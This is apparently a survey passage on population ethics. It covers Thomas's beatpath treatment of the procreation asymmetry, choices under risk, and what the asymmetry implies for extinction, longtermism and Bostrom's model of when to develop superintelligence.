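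Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, observe that a wide version of Podgorski's theory would avoid that example, because Amy at 100 would then defeat Bobby at 1. They offer another example that the wide version would not avoid. In one instance, there are three options: Barney exists alone at 0, Barney exists at 1,001 and Betty at −1,000, or Barney exists at 0 and Betty at 1,000. Podgorski's rule permits the second option, in which Betty is miserable.

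### Thomas's repair

Elections produce the same kind of circle. A majority can prefer x to y, another y to z, and another z to x, even though every voter is consistent. Thomas borrows a remedy from voting theory, Schulze's "beatpath" method, and puts the strength of our reasons in place of the size of a majority. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of options, work out which we ought to choose and how strong the reasons are.
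2. Look for paths from one option to another in which we ought to take every step. A path is only as strong as its weakest step.
3. Option x beats option y if the strongest path from y to x is stronger than the strongest path from x to y.
4. An option is permissible if no other option beats it.

With finitely many options, at least one is always permissible, and a Condorcet winner is always the only permissible one. Thomas prefers this rule to Vong's suggested rule, which adds up the reasons for and against each option. Under Vong's rule, trivially duplicating an option can change which options are permissible. For example, if three options form an evenly balanced circle, and the agent could carry out one of them with or without twitching her nose, listing both versions can make another option compulsory.

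The theory still needs a score for each pair. Call people necessary if they exist under both options and contingent if they exist under only one. For each option, let N be the total welfare of the necessary people, B that of the contingent people with bad lives, and G that of the contingent people with good lives. On the narrow, hard version, the strength of the reasons for choosing x over y is:

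R(x/y) = (N_x − N_y) + [(B_x − B_y) offset by (G_x − G_y)]

"Offset by" means that good lives can bring the preceding number to zero but not past it. For example, creating two people at 10 and one at −1 scores −1 offset by 20, which is 0, so we may create them or not. Good lives cannot offset a loss to a necessary person, so creating two people at 9 while Adam drops from 10 to 9 scores −1, and we ought not to do it.

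The narrow, soft version lets good lives offset losses to necessary people as well. The two wide versions match contingent people across the options, as far as the numbers allow, and compare their average welfare as though they were the same people. Creating a stranger with welfare 10 instead of Eve with welfare 1 then counts as a gain of nine. If one option has more contingent people, the surplus people count against it when their total welfare is negative. When that total is positive, the wide, hard version ignores it, and the wide, soft version lets it offset other considerations.

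Here are the scores for Adam, Eve and Cain:

| Comparison | Narrow, hard | Narrow, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 over 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 over 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 over 3 | 5 | 0 |

On the hard version, the path from 2 to 3 has strength 30, while the path back, through 1, has strength 5, so 3 beats 2. The paths between 1 and 3 have strength 5 in both directions, so neither beats the other. Options 1 and 3 are permissible and option 2 is not. Thomas's diagram of such a cycle uses 10 instead of 30, with the same result.

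On the soft version, 250 units of good new life offset Adam's loss of five units in option 3, so there is no reason to choose 1 over 3. There is still reason to choose 2 over 1 and 3 over 2, and no reason to go the other way, so only option 3 is permissible.

The hard version's even-handed verdict is fragile because it depends on a tie. If Adam had 106 in option 2, the path from 1 to 3 would have strength 6 and we would have to choose 3. If he had 104, we would have to choose 1. A change of one unit in an option that we aren't allowed to choose anyway determines whether we must create Eve and Cain or must not.

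### What the repair costs

All four versions of Thomas's rule avoid both of Thornley's results. They require us to choose Bobby at 100 in the first example and Amy at 100 in the second. But they do so by letting forbidden options affect which of the others are permissible. In the case of Barney and Betty, the rule requires us to create Betty at 1,000, although Barney has 0 whether or not she exists. If making Betty miserable had not been an option, we would have been free not to create her. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good life is never a reason to create someone.

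Existing people can also lose heavily. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe a choice between George alone at 100, George at 101 with Jane at 0, and George at −100 with Jane at 202. They direct it at Thomas's 2022 version of the theory, which drops beatpath and permits only the options that no other option defeats pairwise. That version requires the third option, as does beatpath with either soft formula, even though we may leave George at 100 if the first and third are the only options. The hard versions forbid the third option.

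They do not escape a more general argument. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, a later paper with the same title, considers this choice:

| Option | Ella | Many other people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | do not exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 each |

If only 1 and 3 were available, a supporter of the asymmetry would not require 3, which makes Ella worse off in order to create happy people. When we add option 2, there are four possibilities:

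- Option 1 is permissible, so we may leave Ella in misery when she and everyone else could have had good lives.
- Option 2 is permissible, so there is no limit to how many people we may leave far worse off than they could have been.
- Option 3 is required, so we must make Ella even worse off than in option 1, only because a better option for her was available.
- Every option is wrong.

Campbell proves that any theory on which harmless acts are permissible faces a choice of this kind, and suspects that any theory that supports the asymmetry does too. All four of Thomas's versions require option 3. A defender could say that option 2 rules out option 1, and that the huge gains to the others then rule out option 2. Each step is reasonable, but it is hard to explain to Ella why she should lose a unit of welfare because of an option nobody may choose.

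### Choices that come one at a time

An older worry about cycles is that they can also require a series of switches that leaves someone worse off and no one better off. Suppose we plan to choose option 1 for Adam, Eve and Cain, and get several chances to change the plan before anyone has been conceived. On the hard version, we ought to switch from 1 to 2, and then from 2 to 3. If we are then offered a slightly worse copy of option 1, with Adam alone at 99, we ought to accept that too, since Adam has only 95 in option 3. These three required switches take Adam from 100 to 99 and change nothing else. More rounds with further small penalties could leave him a million units worse off.

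Thomas answers this only for the case where all the options are available at once. The path from the worse copy to the original has strength 5 and the path back has strength 4, so the original beats the copy, and we may not choose the copy. A rule that ignored how much each option wins by would permit the copy, because it lies on the circle with the others. This is a good reason to use beatpath. But Thomas explicitly sets aside choices made in sequence, where we consider two options at a time and the rule requires us to switch each time. If we could foresee the offers, we could use the rule to choose a whole plan and reject any that ends with the copy. We would then need a reason to stick to the plan at the last step, when the rule for two options requires us to abandon it.

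The soft versions are less vulnerable to this problem. They permit the switch from option 3 to the worse copy but do not require it, because the good lives of Eve and Cain offset Adam's loss. They always permit the option with the greatest total welfare, so someone who holds a soft version can refuse any switch that lowers the total.

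## Acting under uncertainty: extinction, the long-term future and AI

In every case so far, we knew how good each life would be. Parents never know this, and any child might have a life worse than no life at all. A theory of the asymmetry that handles risk badly will therefore give wrong answers about ordinary families as well as the distant future.

### A small chance of a bad life

Suppose we can create Eve, whose welfare will depend on a coin toss. She will have 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, but −1 if it lands on its edge. Thomas uses this case against harm minimization. The obvious way to extend that rule to risky choices is to minimize *expected* harm, weighting each possible harm by its probability. If the coin has a one in a million chance of landing on its edge, creating Eve has an expected harm of a millionth of a unit. Not creating her harms nobody, so the rule makes creating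 her wrong, even though her expected welfare is almost 100. The same reasoning would forbid having any child. McDermott's own suggestion for handling risk, which compares Eve's welfare in each state with her expected welfare under the alternative, also implies that creating Eve is wrong.

Thomas thinks it is much closer to the truth to say, roughly, that we may create new people but need not if they would all have good lives in expectation, and that we ought not to create them if they would all have bad lives in expectation. But it is hard to build a general theory around expected welfare, because a person may exist under some outcomes and not others. If we count non-existence as zero, Eve loses 10 units of expected welfare whenever we decline to give her a guaranteed life at 10, so we would have to create her, which takes us back to the total view. Averaging only over the outcomes in which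 she exists is no better, because it would favour a guaranteed life at −10 over a minute chance of a life at −11, even though the second option almost guarantees that she never suffers.

### Reducing risky choices to riskless ones

Thomas proposes three principles about when we must treat two choices the same way, and so avoids defining expected harm. Each principle depends on the combination of outcomes a person faces, such as having welfare 10 if we act and not existing if we don't.

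- **Personwise supervenience:** if each person has the same probability of facing each combination in both choices, we must treat the choices alike.
- **Statewise supervenience:** if the same number of people face each combination in each possible state of the world, we must treat the choices alike, whoever those people are.
- **Scale invariance:** if one choice just multiplies the number of people in the other, giving each copy the same prospects as the original, we must treat the choices alike.

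Thomas proves that, given these principles, a theory's verdicts on riskless choices determine its verdicts on all risky ones. (The proof assumes finitely many outcomes with rational probabilities.) Someone who maximizes total welfare when there is no risk must maximize expected total welfare when there is. Someone who minimizes harm must likewise minimize expected harm, and so cannot avoid the verdict about Eve by treating risk differently. Conversely, verdicts about choices involving only one possible person determine all the others.

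The principles connect Eve's case to mixed addition, where we can create three people with welfare of 10, 10 and −1. Imagine that we can create Ann, Bea and Cat, and that three states of the world are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

In every state, two people have 10 and one has −1, so by statewise supervenience we must treat this choice like the riskless one. But each person also has a two-in-three chance of 10 and a one-in-three chance of −1. By personwise supervenience, we can rearrange the rows so that all three have their bad outcome in the same state. Their outcomes now match in every state, so by scale invariance we can replace them with one person who faces the same odds.

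So if it is wrong to create the mixed group, it is also wrong to create one child with a one-in-three chance of a life at −1. Eve's gamble has the same structure but much better odds. If the coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on its edge, the equivalent risk-free group has 999,999 people at 100 and one at −1. Anyone who thinks it wrong to create that group because of its one bad life must also think it wrong to create Eve. This strengthens the case for offsetting, which until now has rested mainly on the thought that one bad life cannot make it wrong to create a whole population.

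The principles also raise problems for the hard and narrow versions. In costly addition, the hard version forbids lowering Adam from 10 to 9 to create two other people at 9. The equivalent choice for one person is between a one-in-three chance of existing at 10 and the certainty of existing at 9. The hard version requires us to choose the one-in-three chance, even though the person will then probably never exist. Roberts supports the hard version but thinks that either option is permissible in a choice of this kind.

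The narrow version permits creating Eve at 1 instead of a different person at 10. It must therefore also permit the first of these two options: creating Eve at 1 if a fair coin lands heads, or creating her at 10 if it lands tails. Many people would say we should choose the second for her sake. But if we knew how the coin would land, we would be choosing between creating Eve with a good life and not creating her, and the asymmetry permits either. It is hard to see why not knowing should take away that permission.

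One could reject statewise supervenience, the principle that lets us swap people within a state. Thomas replies with an argument based on work by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Suppose we are sure that Abel will have the bad life, but "Abel" might turn out to be Ann, Bea or Cat. If we rewrite the riskless choice using these other names, we get exactly the table above. Thomas admits that this move looks suspicious, but critics of the principle must still explain why one way of picking out future people is the right one.

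### Preventing extinction or improving a drab future

Thomas published a later version of this work in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2022. The comparison below uses the 2019 working paper, which contains additional material on hard versions and cyclic choices.

On the total view, the stakes in human extinction are enormous. If the future could hold 10²⁰ flourishing lives, then replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with an equal chance of that future would justify destroying all the welfare of the eight billion people now alive, ten times over. The asymmetry permits us to choose extinction over the flourishing future in a straight choice between them. But real policies shift probabilities and cost something, so Thomas compares three:

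- **Keep the status quo.** This will probably lead to a great future, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a drab future.
- **Prevent extinction.** This replaces the possible extinction with a great future, at some cost to present people.
- **Improve the future.** This replaces the possible drab future with a great one, at the same cost.

The drab future would have as many people as the great future that could replace it, but they would be different people. Lives in the drab future would on average be barely worth living, and some would be bad. Thomas assumes that the expected total welfare lost in these bad lives is greater than the loss to present people. The two policies that impose this loss on present people have equal expected total welfare, and the status quo has less.

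A small model shows how the verdicts arise. Suppose the great and drab futures each contain one million people. In the great future, everyone has a welfare of 100. In the drab future, half have 10 and half have −10, which rounds the intended slightly positive average to zero. Under the status quo, extinction and the drab future each have a 1% chance. Either policy lowers the total welfare of present people by 10,000 units. The scores use Thomas's four formulas from the previous section.

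| Version | Status quo or prevent extinction? | Status quo or improve? | Prevent extinction or improve? | Permissible when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Either | Improve, by 40,000 | Either | Prevent extinction or improve |
| Narrow, hard | Status quo, by 10,000 | Improve, by 40,000 | Either | Improve |
| Wide, soft | Either | Improve, by 990,000 | Either | Prevent extinction or improve |
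| Wide, hard | Status quo, by 10,000 | Improve, by 990,000 | Improve, by 500,000 | Improve |

None of the four versions requires us to prevent extinction, as Thomas expected. All four also reject the status quo, which Thomas found surprising, particularly for the narrow, soft version, which is intuitively the most permissive.

For the narrow versions, the result depends entirely on the bad lives. The score of 40,000 is the 50,000 units of expected misery we would avoid minus the 10,000-unit loss to present people. If everyone in the drab future had a life just above zero, the narrow, soft version would permit all three policies and the narrow, hard version would require the status quo. The wide versions would still favour improving the future, because they count the difference between a barely good life and a very good one even when different people live them. In a talk on the same work,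 Thomas concluded that a great many views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

The narrow, hard result also depends on a detail of the formula. An alternative formula lets the good lives in each option offset only the bad lives in that option. The good half of the drab future would then cancel its bad half, so nothing would justify the sacrifice needed to improve it, and the status quo would be required. Thomas tentatively rejects this formula because of a simpler case, in which we can create either Eve at 5 and Cain at −1, or Abel alone at 5. The alternative formula permits creating Eve and Cain, although creating Abel gives as much good life with no misery.

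### The longtermist case and the asymmetry

Longtermists hold that the most important feature of our actions is often their effect on the far future. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) deliberately make the cautious assumption that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then 100 trillion. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could reduce the risk of extinction this century by one in two million. This is equivalent to saving 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.

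Nearly all of those 50 million are people who would otherwise never exist. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same reduction in risk saves 4,000 lives in expectation, at $5 million each. The asymmetry therefore removes most of the longtermist figure, though a disaster that killed everyone would still be terrible for its victims. Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that extinction might not be so bad on person-affecting or asymmetric views, and might even be good. They argue that people who hold these views should still be longtermists, because we can also affect how well future people live. Thomas's comparison partly supports this argument, but on the narrow versions it does so only where there is misery to prevent.

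They also argue that longtermist action is a duty, because we must do what has the best effects when those effects are much better than the alternatives and the extra personal sacrifice is small. For example, you may refuse to wade into a pond to fetch a child's football, but not to save a drowning child. A supporter of the asymmetry can agree that a long, happy future would be far better than extinction and still reject the comparison, because the drowning child exists and would have a complaint if you walked away, whereas a person who is never created would not. Increasing the number of possible future people does not settle this disagreement, which is about whether the benefits of creating happy people give us any duty to create them.

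Narveson took a more radical position in his 1967 article, denying that a universe with people in it is morally better, as such, than one without. Roberts defends a qualified form of this neutrality in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), arguing that, other things equal, it is neither better nor worse for humanity to die out, provided that no available alternative would be better still for the additional people who would exist if humanity survived. Roberts is responding to McMahan, who considers extinction the worst practically possible outcome.

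McMahan uses Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that would make everyone now alive as happy as possible but also infertile. He argues that if it would be bad for everyone to take the pill, this must be because of the people who would never exist, so those people must matter for their own sakes. Roberts agrees that they matter, but her view, variabilism, gives no moral weight to the loss of missing out on existence. McMahan's conclusion therefore needs the further premise that this loss counts as much as a loss suffered by someone who exists, but the two sides dispute that premise.

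McMahan also presents a version of mixed addition in which we could populate a distant planet where most people would have good lives but it is statistically certain that some would not. McMahan thinks the asymmetry forbids this. Roberts thinks we may populate the planet because each possible person has a very good chance of a good life, and we accept such gambles elsewhere. This reasoning does not assume that some people's happiness makes up for other people's misery. Suppose your child will have a lifetime welfare of zero unless you take a risk that will probably make the child's life much better but might make it miserable. Taking the risk seems permissible even if it turns out badly.

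This reason for allowing the planet to be populated does not rely on offsetting, but it works only while nobody knows who will be miserable. If we knew that Abel would be miserable, we could not tell him that he had good odds. Statewise supervenience implies that this knowledge should make no difference, so Roberts must either reject that principle or accept offsetting. Roberts also holds that a planet where some people are miserable is a worse outcome than an empty one. Any long human future will contain some bad lives, so this ranking seems to make extinction the better outcome in practice, even if it is permissible to prevent it.

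McMahan concedes, in a passage that Roberts quotes, that his own position has a difficulty. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, so is the reason to avoid extinction. But if the reason to create a happy person is strong enough to explain why extinction would be so terrible, it will also require people to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) tries to explain why humanity's survival matters without assuming any reason to create happy people. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. The proper response to some valuable things is to protect them, not to produce as many of them as possible. For things that can last, such as species and languages, this normally includes wanting them to survive. Someone can therefore want humanity to continue while being neutral about how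 many happy people there are.

This separates the two questions, but it does not lead to the longtermist conclusion. A value that depends on humanity's survival need not increase with each additional life, and a modest population might preserve it as well as a vast one. Frick leaves open how strong our reasons to sustain humanity are and exactly what they are reasons to do. Thomas likewise allows that considerations other than welfare might require us to choose a flourishing future over extinction, but not if this meant sacrifices anywhere near as large as those the total view would justify.

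### AI and the people who exist now

Greaves and colleagues use advanced AI as their main example of how we can affect the far future without affecting whether humanity survives. AI systems may come to make important decisions for governments and other institutions, and they could last indefinitely because their code can be copied. Giving them the right values could therefore have very long-lasting benefits. Greaves and colleagues calculate that if £1 billion of grants reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, a £10,000 donation could do as much good as saving 10,000 lives. They estimate that the same donation to the best charities focused on helping people in the short term would save about four.

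They define such a catastrophe as one that makes humanity's future nearly worthless, and under the asymmetry it matters how that happens. If AI killed everyone, we would have a duty to prevent it because existing people would die, but not because future happy lives would be lost. If it left future people with lives barely worth living, the wide versions would count the difference between those lives and the better ones that others might have had. If it made their lives miserable, all versions would count the misery. We therefore can't apply the figure of 10,000 lives under the asymmetry without knowing which kind of catastrophe the money would prevent.

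Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best for existing people to develop AI that far exceeds human abilities. The simplest model compares launching it immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it goes well, advances in medicine raise this to about 1,400 years, and if it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of disaster, launching increases life expectancy when:

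(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success would extend life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit falls to about 33%. When further safety work can reduce the risk, waiting is often better than launching immediately. Many of Bostrom's models favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

The 97% threshold is so high partly because the calculation gives no weight to the future generations who would never exist after a disaster. The asymmetry also gives us no duty to create them, but if one of the paths would create people with bad lives, their misery would count against that path. Bostrom's calculation omits this misery and sets aside digital minds that might have moral status. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply defending the paper presents the focus on existing people as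 possibly part of a more plausible view, not as the correct view overall. A supporter of the asymmetry could at most accept the calculation as the part of their view that covers people who exist anyway.
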